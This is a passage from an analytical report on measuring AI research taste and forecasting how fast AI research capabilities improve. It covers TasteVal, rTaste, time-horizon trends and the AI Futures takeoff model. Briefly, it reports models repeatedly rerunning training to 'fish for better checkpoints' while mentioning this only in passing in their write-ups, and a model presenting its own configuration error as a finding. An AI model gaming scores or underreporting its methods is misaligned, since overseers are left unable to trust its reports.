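Until December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The final score has doubled every 14.6 months throughout (8.4 to 29.8), with no clear change of pace.

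Faster progress in general doesn't explain much of the change. Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before the break and every 4.6 points after it.

The two trends can differ because early improvements take less compute than later ones. In the imaginary example, the final score rises by 0.3 from each model to the next, but the compute multiplier first triples and then rises nearly sevenfold. The expert needed 24 of the 36 hours to get from 0.8 to 1.0, so a model that can match this last stretch has a much higher multiplier.

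The real results follow a similar pattern. Across the 17 frontier models in Jaffe and Sherburn's trend, each increase of about 0.18 in the final score goes with a doubling of the compute multiplier. A straight line between the score and the logarithm of the multiplier fits about as well (R² = 0.96) as their two separate trends over time. If the final score s doubles every 14.6 months, it rises by about 0.047s a month, so the compute multiplier should double in about

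0.18 / (0.047 × s) months

That is about 13 months when the score is 0.3 and just under 4 months when it is 1.0. Steady growth in final scores could therefore produce most of the apparent acceleration. This doesn't make the three-month figure wrong, because a company short of chips cares how much computing it saves. But the figure is weak evidence that models suddenly began to improve faster as researchers in December 2025.

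If the multiplier doubled every three months, it would grow 16-fold in a year, from 2.3 to about 37. A model would then need only about an hour to match what an expert does in 40 hours. Opus 5.5 now spends nearly two hours of computing on an average experiment, so its successor would have to match the expert's whole run before finishing one experiment of that size. Jaffe and Sherburn can keep extending the scale by comparing new models with older ones, but the multiplier would then no longer describe a direct comparison that could be run with an expert.

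### How good the experts were

The human baseline comes from 24 experts, with at least two on each task and three on average. Jaffe and Sherburn use the best attempt on each task. If the experts on a task are a random sample of n people from their field, the best of them will on average be at this percentile:

100 × n / (n + 1)

For three people that is the 75th percentile, and for two it is the 67th, so the baseline represents a good expert rather than one of the best in the field. It is still demanding in one respect, because it uses the best of several human attempts, while the models' main results don't come from picking their best runs.

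The interval of 1.15 to 4.37 doesn't account for luck in which experts were recruited. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by resampling the tasks and the models' runs but kept the human results fixed. With a stronger group of experts, the multiplier for Opus 5.5 might have been below 1. The trend is more reliable, because a change in the human baseline would raise or lower all the models' multipliers together.

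The experts may have needed time to get used to the set-up. The monitor rejected 5.6 of their experiments per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the descriptions left out too much. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 GPU-hours than in the first 10. Rejected experiments use no computing, so the rejections probably had little effect on the compute multiplier, but they took up the experts' time and so added to their cost.

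TasteVal has a reference point for human performance but no human distribution. Jaffe and Sherburn mention a large variance among the human runs, and with more experts they could measure it. They could then give each model a percentile, and they could also convert doublings of the compute multiplier into standard deviations (SDs):

SDs per doubling = log 2 / log f

Here f is the factor by which computing needs differ between an average expert and one who is 1 SD better. If f is 2, each doubling equals 1 SD, so the recent trend of four doublings a year equals 4 SDs a year. If f is 4, it equals only 2 SDs a year. Forecasters need a similar figure for the taste slope.

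The existing runs could give a first estimate of f. If the spread is the same on all eight tasks, pooling the 24 runs would measure it with a standard error of about 18%. But separating skill from luck would require the same people to attempt several tasks. At 67 hours each, all eight would take one expert more than three months of full-time work. Recruiting 30 experts per task instead would cost about $2.2 million at the current price per run. A sample of that size would be enough to describe the middle of the distribution but not the top 1%.

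### What makes TasteVal easier than research

TasteVal gives the researcher a quick and accurate score to aim at, which real projects often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this helps by hiding the scoring program and validation data on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the score and would presumably also have done worse without it, so 0.54 understates how Opus 5 compares with people when neither has the score.

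The models also did well without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some only tuned a standard recipe, others combined known techniques, and a few substantially changed one of the techniques. None of the model or human submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. Of the human submissions, 72% combined known techniques and 20% tuned a standard recipe. The tasks may not require invention, at least within 40 GPU-hours.

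Human experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, and the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment. They later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

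### Models that choose their own questions

Kanke's rTaste starts from a recent paper instead of a set problem. Kanke gave six models seven papers on language technology, all from August and September 2026, so that the models would have few follow-up studies to copy. Each model read a paper and its code, searched the literature and proposed five small experiments, once working alone and once as a team of several copies of itself.

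For every experiment, the model had to name a statistic and a threshold in advance. It then estimated the probability that the result would pass the threshold and ranked its five experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate coding agent attempted all 415 proposed experiments, including those the model had ranked last. Running only the favorites would not have shown whether the rejected experiments were better.

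Two AI models searched for earlier work on each question, and three AI auditors judged the results. By their standards, 194 of the experiments (47%) were sound, valuable and new. An experiment counted as sound if it followed its plan and gave valid evidence, and as new if neither search found close earlier work.

That is a fairly low bar for originality, because an obvious idea can still be new if the paper came out a few weeks ago. AI reviewers judged that 73 of the 194 also went beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would think of. Across all the experiments, 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, all four larger models began with the same check of an argument in the paper's appendix, whether they worked alone or as teams.

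The models' rankings were of limited help in finding the best experiments. A model's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick from five. But it did only 3 percentage points better than the experiment the model had written down first, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15, so ranking might have a moderate benefit that seven papers are too few to detect. The top-ranked experiments were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

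One reason is that models tended to rank experiments in the order they had written them, and they wrote the obvious ones first. When Kanke asked the models to list likely follow-ups using only the paper, the lists included 61% of the experiments written first but only 35% of those written fifth. First choices also passed their thresholds more often than last choices (47% against 29%). The models may therefore have favored experiments that were likely to succeed over more informative ones.

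The models could predict results to some extent. Kanke measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the result passed and 0 if it didn't. The models scored 0.192, where lower is better, and a forecaster who knew only the usual pass rate would have scored 0.240. However, a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and the five plans, so searching the literature and designing the experiments had given the original model no measurable advantage.

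The pass rate is a poor measure of taste because the models set their own thresholds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the whole confidence interval to clear the threshold, and 25% of their sound experiments passed. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 usually required only the point estimate to clear it, and 52% of theirs passed. In one case, four proposals tested the same idea, and reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points, and the fourth failed because its threshold was 8 points.

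### AI auditors and no human participants

Every label in rTaste comes from an AI model, so the figure of 194 depends on how good the auditors are. In a small check, another model planted one error in each of ten finished experiments. By majority vote, the auditors caught eight of the errors and raised no false alarms on the originals. Subtle flaws in an experiment's design may be harder to notice than these planted errors.

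The auditors often disagreed. Kanke measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when two judges always agree. Kappa was between 0.56 and 0.69 for research value, but only 0.09 to 0.32 for whether an experiment had followed its plan. The two models that searched for earlier work agreed only weakly (kappa 0.27). One classified 387 of the 415 experiments as distinct from earlier work, and the other only 298.

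Two of the three auditors were also among the six models that proposed experiments, and these two also wrote all the code. The auditors weren't told which model's work they were judging, but models may still share preferences. Rankings agreed more between models from the same company than between models from different companies. The auditors also saw the results before judging an experiment's value, and they ranked sound experiments higher when the result had passed its threshold. Their rankings therefore partly reflected success, which a researcher choosing experiments in advance couldn't have known about.

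Without human participants, we can't tell whether 38% is a good result. Experienced researchers might also struggle to pick the best of their own five ideas, just as the experts in Wen and colleagues' study struggled to predict which of two methods would work. The models also had little incentive to rank carefully, because they had information that every experiment would run.

### Doing well at one and not the other

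Three models took part in both studies:

| Model | Compute multiplier in TasteVal | Sound, valuable and new in rTaste | Original and beyond the paper in rTaste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 65% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 53% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 59% | 60% |

Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier in TasteVal, but GPT-6 Astra's share of original experiments in rTaste was four times that of Opus 5.5. The three multipliers are too uncertain to rank the models, and AI reviewers decided which experiments were original. Still, the table contains no evidence that a model that raises scores efficiently will also come up with unusual questions.

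The results of the two studies are compatible because the models had different tasks. In TasteVal a model runs about 20 experiments in a row and sees a score after most of them, so a model with only modest foresight could do well by learning quickly from its mistakes. In rTaste a model has to rank its ideas before seeing any results.

TasteVal provides some evidence that the models' foresight is modest. In a side test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the maximum that random variation in training allows. This fits rTaste's finding that models predict results better than a base rate but far from perfectly.

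Feedback is not enough when a task requires a new idea. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which asks for a new training method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published improvement. The figure was 35% before Owen and Bye adjusted for how much its method slowed training, but even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. The same model's final score in TasteVal was 0.92, close to the best expert's. The two tests set very different standards, since a published breakthrough is harder to match than the work of two or three hired experts, but they also require very different kinds of work.

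In InnovationEval, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also handled random variation badly. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

A similar split between study design and choice of question appears outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

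Kanke suggests a follow-up that would combine the strengths of both October studies. A model would get a fixed research budget, divide it among its own experiments and change the plan after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget to provide the missing baseline. With enough of them, the study could show the distribution of human ability for a larger part of research taste than TasteVal covers. Somebody would still have to decide which results were valuable, and a panel of human judges would be slower and more expensive than the AI auditors.

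## How fast different skills improve

Research requires engineering, foresight and a sense of which questions matter. The October 2026 studies suggest that a model can be strong in one of these and ordinary in another. A forecaster with good data on only one has to assume how fast the others improve. Comparisons across other kinds of work show that this assumption is risky.

### Time horizons outside software

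In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared time horizons in software with those in other kinds of work, using nine existing benchmarks with some information about how long the tasks take people:

| Kind of work | 50% time horizon | Doubling time | Main weakness of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months | Many human times are estimates |
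| Using websites and desktop programs | 40–100 times shorter | Similar | Few benchmarks, some with overall scores only |
| Driving (Tesla's software) | Not directly comparable | About 20 months | A different method |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful | None | Longer videos are barely harder |

METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use was at a much lower level than software but was growing about as fast. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, so at one doubling every four months it would reach software's current level in a little under two years. At the pace of Tesla's driving software, the same 5.6 doublings would take more than nine years.

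The figures for computer use are among the least certain. For OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, METR did not have scores broken down by task length, so it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Its model is

success rate = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

where t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's time horizon and σ is the logistic function. METR set the slope β at 0.6, the average from its software tasks. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of ten-minute tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is about 2 minutes. With a slope of 0.3, it is about 25 seconds. OSWorld's makers also traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so the short horizon may partly reflect poor tools.

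Some of the human completion times are rough even in the fields with better data. METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on one set of mathematics problems. For another set, he divided the exam's three hours among the questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest.

METR also points out that when AI automates AI research will probably depend on the last skills to be automated. Its comparison provides little evidence about those skills because it included hardly any fields with short horizons. For example, it left out most of what managers and nurses do.

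### What sped up, and what didn't

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four metrics: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizon, a group of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. For each metric, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date and compared the curves' predictions for the next six months. They then moved the date forward and repeated this.

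Progress had sped up on the first three metrics. A pair of straight lines predicted it best, one for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the index, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others, according to Epoch AI. Gaining the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would take 1.4 years at the faster rate and 3.3 years at the slower one.

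WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. This matters for forecasts of AI research because WeirdML tests machine learning. Epoch AI suggests the reason is that developers have not trained their models for its unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. But the data include only about a year of models from before the change, so the analysis could have missed a moderate speed-up.

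An analysis of 21 language models using the ADeLe scales, which rate questions by the abilities they demand, found no change in the pace of improvement. The best models' scores rose along nearly straight lines in all ten groups of abilities except attention and search. The volume scale measures how long a task takes, and each of its higher levels represents tasks about ten times as long as the level below, so a straight line on that scale means exponential growth in task length, as in METR's data.

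This conflicts with Epoch AI's result less than it seems to. The ADeLe analysts fitted only straight lines, which can't show a change of pace, and judged by eye that the fit was good. No question in the set is rated above level 5, yet the trend has passed level 5 in all ten groups, so the estimates for the newest models are extrapolations. The analysis also left out Anthropic's Claude models and anything involving images or tools.

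The ADeLe trends also can't show which ability is improving fastest relative to people. Romero and colleagues' rough estimates of how many people reach each level imply that one level of volume is equivalent to 15 levels of spatial reasoning. Two abilities whose trend lines have the same slope could therefore be progressing through the human range at very different rates.

Progress is uneven partly because different investments improve different skills. Zhou and colleagues, who developed ADeLe, found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, whereas models that reason at length do better at logic, mathematics, abstraction and understanding other minds. Which skills improve fastest may therefore depend on whether developers are building bigger models or concentrating on reasoning.

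### The same data with a different forecast

If one kind of improvement runs out, the overall trend may slow down. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, build a forecast around this possibility. They use METR's results for 15 models that were the best of their time, and separate the abilities of the basic model from the contribution of reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

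γ₁ and γ₂ are constants estimated from the data. Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, with growth that slows after the midpoint and then levels off. For models without reasoning, the last term is zero. Because the two parts multiply, reasoning can keep the total growing after the base has slowed down. The estimated midpoints are November 2024 for the base curve and June 2026 for the reasoning curve.

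METR's exponential trend and this model give similar horizons until about July 2026. After that, METR's trend keeps climbing, while this model levels off unless a new breakthrough adds a third S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can look exponential until the last one passes its midpoint. On this view, past exponential growth shows only that new breakthroughs kept arriving in time to sustain it.

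The plateau comes partly from the choice of model, since a model made only of S-curves must eventually level off and the data can only influence when. Epoch AI also separated reasoning models from the rest, but it fit straight lines to the logarithm of the time horizon and found faster growth.

Ge and colleagues judge the fits by squared errors in the horizon itself, not in its logarithm. Missing a three-hour horizon by 20%, or 36 minutes, therefore adds 1,296 to the total, while missing a one-minute horizon by 100% adds only 1. As a result, the few most recent models largely determine which curve looks best, and METR's curve is at a disadvantage because METR fitted it to logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that their model has more parameters. They present their model as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they still consider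 plausible too.

Results since February 2026 are evidence against an early plateau. The paper also fits a single S-curve that reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint in June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, which suggests a ceiling of roughly four hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the best models had apparently far exceeded that ceiling.

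The two-part model's forecasts also seem to have been too low. Starting from o3, METR's trend of a doubling every seven months gives a horizon of less than 7 hours by May 2026, and the two-part model gave similar figures over that period. METR changed its task set in January, and horizons this long are hard to measure, but only a very large measurement error would make either forecast correct. The paper's warning about breakthroughs still applies, since nobody can tell from the trend alone when the next one will come.

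### Uneven profiles in 2026

The best models of late 2026 still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 of these questions, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answer 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The benchmark's main score is much stricter, because a model gets credit for a group only if it answers each of the four variants correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all.

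These are the strict scores for two pairs of successive models:

| Type of question | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following procedures | 70.8% | 83.3% | 92.5% | 98.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 81.5% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Space and position | 33.4% | 74.3% | 84.0% | 90.1% |
| Vision | 30.5% | 62.4% | 73.9% | 90.2% |

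Anthropic's Fable improved most where it had been weakest. Its vision score doubled, while its score on reasoning and language barely changed. High scores have less room to rise, but that explains only part of the difference, because the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) increased almost fourfold on vision and nearly sixfold on space and position, but only twofold on mathematics. Fable 5.2 also refused fewer harmless questions, which explains a small part of the gain. A low score in one model is therefore poor evidence that a skill will improve slowly.

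Vision still accounts for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, and more reasoning does little to help. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its mathematics score fell by 42 points and its vision score by only 3. This fits the view that reasoning models brought faster progress in some skills than in others. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a similar weakness with a larger set of questions, all of which people can solve. The best of the eight models it tested got only 65.6% right, even with three tries per question.

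These benchmarks use questions chosen to suit people, so they don't show that models see worse than people in general. Humanity's First Exam included an original question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and at least three of the four people who tried it got it right. Even so, individuals answered 90.8% of these questions correctly on average, less than the best models did on a single try.

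Nobody gave people the strict test. If a person's mistakes were random, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶). People would do better if their mistakes were concentrated on a few questions, but a model that scores 62% on the strict test may still be more consistent than people.

The models' weaknesses are almost the reverse of people's. On the 315 original questions from which the final set came, people did worst on mathematics and procedures (76%) and best on vision (84%). On the final set, the models scored 98% on mathematics and procedures and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The two sets of questions differ, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

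Epoch AI has also tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. It grades their work by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment.

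In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A good engineer could set the limit too low, but misinterpreting the failures shows a lack of research taste, which includes drawing the right conclusion from a result.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two are nearly level on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The order is reversed on Humanity's First Exam, where GPT-6.2 Astra has an overall strict score of 92.4% and Fable 5.2 has 73.7%. Hong's averages are imprecise because they cover so few staff tasks, but gaps of 17 and 19 points in opposite directions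 are hard to explain if each model has a single level of ability.

If the two rounds of staff tasks are comparable, they also show that a short trend can be unreliable. Fable gained 17 points from one version to the next, and Astra gained nothing.

Forecasters would expect very different rates of progress at games depending on which game's results they knew. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a test based on a complex board game, whose results suggested that AI has trouble learning from experience.

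### When an average misleads

Suppose a job depends on two skills. An AI system starts 2 SDs above the human mean in one and gains 1.0 SD a year. In the other it starts 1 SD below the mean and gains 0.3 SDs a year. Their average starts at +0.5 and rises by 0.65 a year, so it reaches +3 after

(3 − 0.5) / 0.65 ≈ 3.8 years

The slower skill takes much longer:

(3 − (−1)) / 0.3 ≈ 13.3 years

| Years from the start | Faster skill | Slower skill | Average |
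|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| 1 | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| 3.8 | +5.8 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| 13.3 | +15.3 | +3.0 | +9.2 |

When the average reaches +3, the system is barely above the human mean in the slower skill. Whether this matters depends on how the skills combine in the job.

The average is a reasonable guide if strength in one skill can make up for weakness in the other. In TasteVal, for example, learning from many experiments can compensate for modest foresight. Good engineering makes this easier, because a researcher who can test ideas quickly and with few resources doesn't need to predict as well which one will work.

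If a job needs two skills, AI can't do it until the slower-improving skill is good enough. Suppose each experiment is a training run that takes three months and most of a company's chips. The company can't try many ideas, so someone has to pick good ones in advance, and excellent code won't save a badly chosen run. Coding skill and skill at choosing experiments can therefore substitute for each other when experiments are small, but not when they are large. Anyone forecasting AI research has to specify whether small or large experiments drive progress.

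Companies can also leave the weak part of a job to people. If that part takes 20% of the working time and AI does the rest almost instantly, the whole job can be done up to five times faster (1 / 0.2). Further progress in the stronger skill then adds no more speed. Such a speedup can still change research a lot, long before AI can do the whole job.

An error in the slower skill's rate changes the forecast for that skill much more than the forecast for the average. If the slower skill gains 0.2 SDs a year instead of 0.3, the average reaches +3 after 4.2 years and the slower skill after 20. At 0.4 SDs a year, the average takes 3.6 years and the slower skill takes 10. For a job that needs both skills, better data on the slower one would be far more useful than another precise measurement of the faster one.

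The example also assumes that both rates stay constant, which may be too pessimistic about the slower skill. Developers have a strong reason to work on a weakness once it limits how well AI can do a valuable job. If the slower skill sped up to 1.0 SD a year after the first four years, it would reach +3 in about 6.8 years in total instead of 13.3. Fable's large gain on vision shows that a weak skill can improve quickly, though other weak skills may not.

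### The skills with the best human data

An exam board that ranks thousands of people needs tasks that each person can finish in a few hours and that markers can score cheaply and consistently. Developers want similar tasks for reinforcement learning, which requires scoring many attempts. The tests with the best data on human percentiles may therefore cover the skills that AI improves at fastest. Ryan Greenblatt bases his estimate of the rate of progress mostly on such tests.

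Epoch AI's acceleration study supports this concern, because the three metrics that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming. METR expects benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work in the same field, because benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score. It adds that researchers may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress in the following months. If so, published benchmarks would show faster progress than a random sample of skills.

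Ease of marking can't be the whole explanation, however. A computer can score WeirdML automatically, yet progress there did not speed up. Counting objects in a picture takes a person about a minute and has a definite answer, but models remained weak at it while they were winning mathematics contests. Developers' training choices probably matter too, and they don't train equally for everything that is easy to mark.

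There is also evidence of rapid progress on work that is hard to grade. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and graphic design. Human reviewers compare each result with a paid professional's work and judge whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more of these projects than their predecessors.

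Those projects are still well defined. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests, and found that the tasks were too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. A freelancer with a clear brief doesn't have to decide what is worth making, whereas choosing a research question is largely a matter of deciding what is worth studying. So the freelance results suggest that AI can improve quickly at work that only people can judge, but they don't show whether it can do so when nobody has specified the work.

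The staff tasks come closer to this. Fable's apparent gain of 17 points on them suggests that models can improve quickly at open-ended work too, though the gain may have come mainly from the better-defined tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, models in October could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

Exam results probably overstate how fast AI moves through the human range in research taste, but nobody can say by how much. A direct comparison would require rates of improvement for both exam skills and research taste, measured in standard deviations of human performance. The Remote Labor Index compares AI's work on each project with one professional's, and Epoch AI's staff tasks have a single passing standard, so neither measures the variation among people needed to calculate such a rate.

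### One general ability or several

If a single general ability determined performance on every skill, forecasters could use a model's scores on skills with good data to predict its performance on the rest, so missing data would matter less.

A single score can summarize much of a model's performance, which suggests that a general factor underlies different skills. The Rosetta Stone model and Epoch AI's index both combine dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, and the results largely match users' impressions of which models are better. A plausible mechanism is that larger models trained on more data tend to improve at many things at once. METR found growth in all the fields for which it could estimate a trend, and the ADeLe analysis found growth in all ten groups of abilities.

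However, much of this agreement could come from release dates. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything, so scores across several years will be highly correlated even if developers improved each skill separately. Comparing models from the same period is a better test, and the single number does worse on it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. The relative performance of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra differs far more between Humanity's First Exam and the staff tasks.

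The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab cites four papers that found a few separate abilities behind benchmark scores, such as reasoning, language modeling and following instructions. It also notes that human skills come in a fairly predictable order. Someone who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about where things are, but a model may manage only the chemistry. Even if people and models both have a general factor, it needn't be the same one.

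Sometimes even a narrow skill doesn't behave like a single ability. Humanity's First Exam groups its questions into sets of four variants that require the same skill. Among the top 12 models, 61–85% of the groups with any failure had only one failed variant, whereas a model that lacked the skill should fail all four. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing closely related ones.

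A general factor seems to explain much of the improvement from one generation of models to the next, and much less of the difference between models released together. Forecasters care mainly about improvement over time, but a general factor doesn't make all skills improve at the same rate. In the two-skill example, suppose a developer releases one model a year. Scores on the two skills are then perfectly correlated across the models, and a single factor explains both, yet they reach +3 SDs more than 12 years apart. To predict the slower skill from the faster one, a forecaster has to know how much the slower skill gains for each SD the faster one gains, which requires measuring both.

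## What forecasts use where data on research skill are missing

Without such measurements, the AI Futures Project had to assume three things when it built its forecasting model in December 2025: how much human researchers differ in research taste, how good AI's taste would be once AI had taken over coding, and how quickly it would improve from there. It estimated the human differences from surveys, guessed the starting level, and based the rate of improvement on progress in other skills.

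### Taste as a multiplier

The AI Futures Model treats research taste as a multiplier on the value of experiments. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that someone with five times better taste gets five times as much value from the same computing power for experiments. Faster coding has a more limited effect, because a company that could write any program instantly would still have a limited number of chips for experiments. Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labor would speed up research about 15-fold in the model, though the forecasters' 90% interval runs from 2-fold to 201-fold.

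Human taste follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. METR's Thomas Kwa summarized the equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forecasters' post about the model. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SDs higher, has a taste of 3.7. Each SD therefore multiplies taste by

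3.7^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.53

AI taste rises by a fixed number of SDs for each OOM of effective compute, and the same formula converts those SDs into taste, including beyond the human range:

| SDs above the median researcher | Taste |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3.1 (about the best human researcher) | 3.7 |
| 9.3 ("superintelligent AI researcher") | 51 |

The last row is one of the model's milestones. The AI Futures Project defines it as an AI that is ahead of the best human researcher by twice as many standard deviations as that researcher is ahead of the median researcher.

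A company's overall taste is the average across its researchers, and AI replaces everyone it is better than. AI at the level of the median researcher would raise that average by about 12%, because it would replace only the weaker half. AI one standard deviation above the median would raise the average by 46%, and AI at the level of the best researcher would more than triple it.

### When taste alone makes progress accelerate

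Whether the loop between better taste and better AI speeds up depends on two numbers. One is m, the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of effective compute. The other is β, the number of doublings of accumulated research needed for each doubling of software efficiency. The higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

The taste slope s, in SDs per OOM, determines m:

m = s × log₂(1.53) / log₂(10) ≈ 0.18s

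A footnote in the December post implies that β is 0.315 and m is 0.248 in the median case, so the taste slope is about 1.35 SDs per OOM. With those values, making software ten times as efficient takes about 2.1 times as much accumulated research (10^0.315) but improves AI taste only 1.8-fold (10^0.248), so taste improves more slowly than ideas become harder to find.

The same two numbers show how much progress slows down. For taste to double, accumulated research has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/m), or about 2.4. Each doubling therefore takes 2.4 times as much research as the one before, but the company now does research twice as fast:

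time for a doubling / time for the previous one = 2^(β/m) / 2 ≈ 1.2

The AI Futures Project reports that each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If m were greater than β, the doublings would get faster, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity. This acceleration can't continue forever, and the full model includes a limit on how good taste can get.

### How much depends on the slope

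Holding everything else at the median values, small changes in the slope produce very different futures:

| Taste slope (SDs per OOM) | m | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Five doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 2.2 | 42 years |
| 1.2 | 0.22 | 1.3 | 9.8 years |
| 1.35 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 7.5 years |
| 1.7 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 5.1 years |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.9 | 4.1 years |
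| 3 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 3.0 years |

Taste-driven progress would accelerate at rates above about 1.7 SDs per OOM and slow down at rates below that. A forecaster who used Redwood Research's published guess of about 1.2, based largely on exams and contests, would expect a slowdown, while one who used the estimate of 2–4 from AlphaGo Zero would expect acceleration.

The dividing line itself moves with the other two assumptions. These are the slopes needed for acceleration:

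| Taste of the 99.9th-percentile researcher (median = 1) | If β is 0.315 | If β is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| 3.7 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The higher β is the midpoint of the range from 0.3 to 1 that Kwa uses in his own simpler model. The AI Futures Project's estimate, which it describes as fairly aggressive, is close to the bottom of that range. With the midpoint, taste would have to improve more than twice as fast as in the December median case for progress to accelerate.

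Since nobody knows these numbers, the forecasters ran many simulations with different values for each. In 38% of them, m was greater than β, so successive doublings got faster. In 17%, each doubling took less than 70% as long as the one before. These percentages suggest that the ratio of m to β varies across the simulations by roughly a factor of three in either direction. The 38% therefore mostly reflects the forecasters' uncertainty, and better data on the slope could move it close to zero or well above one half.

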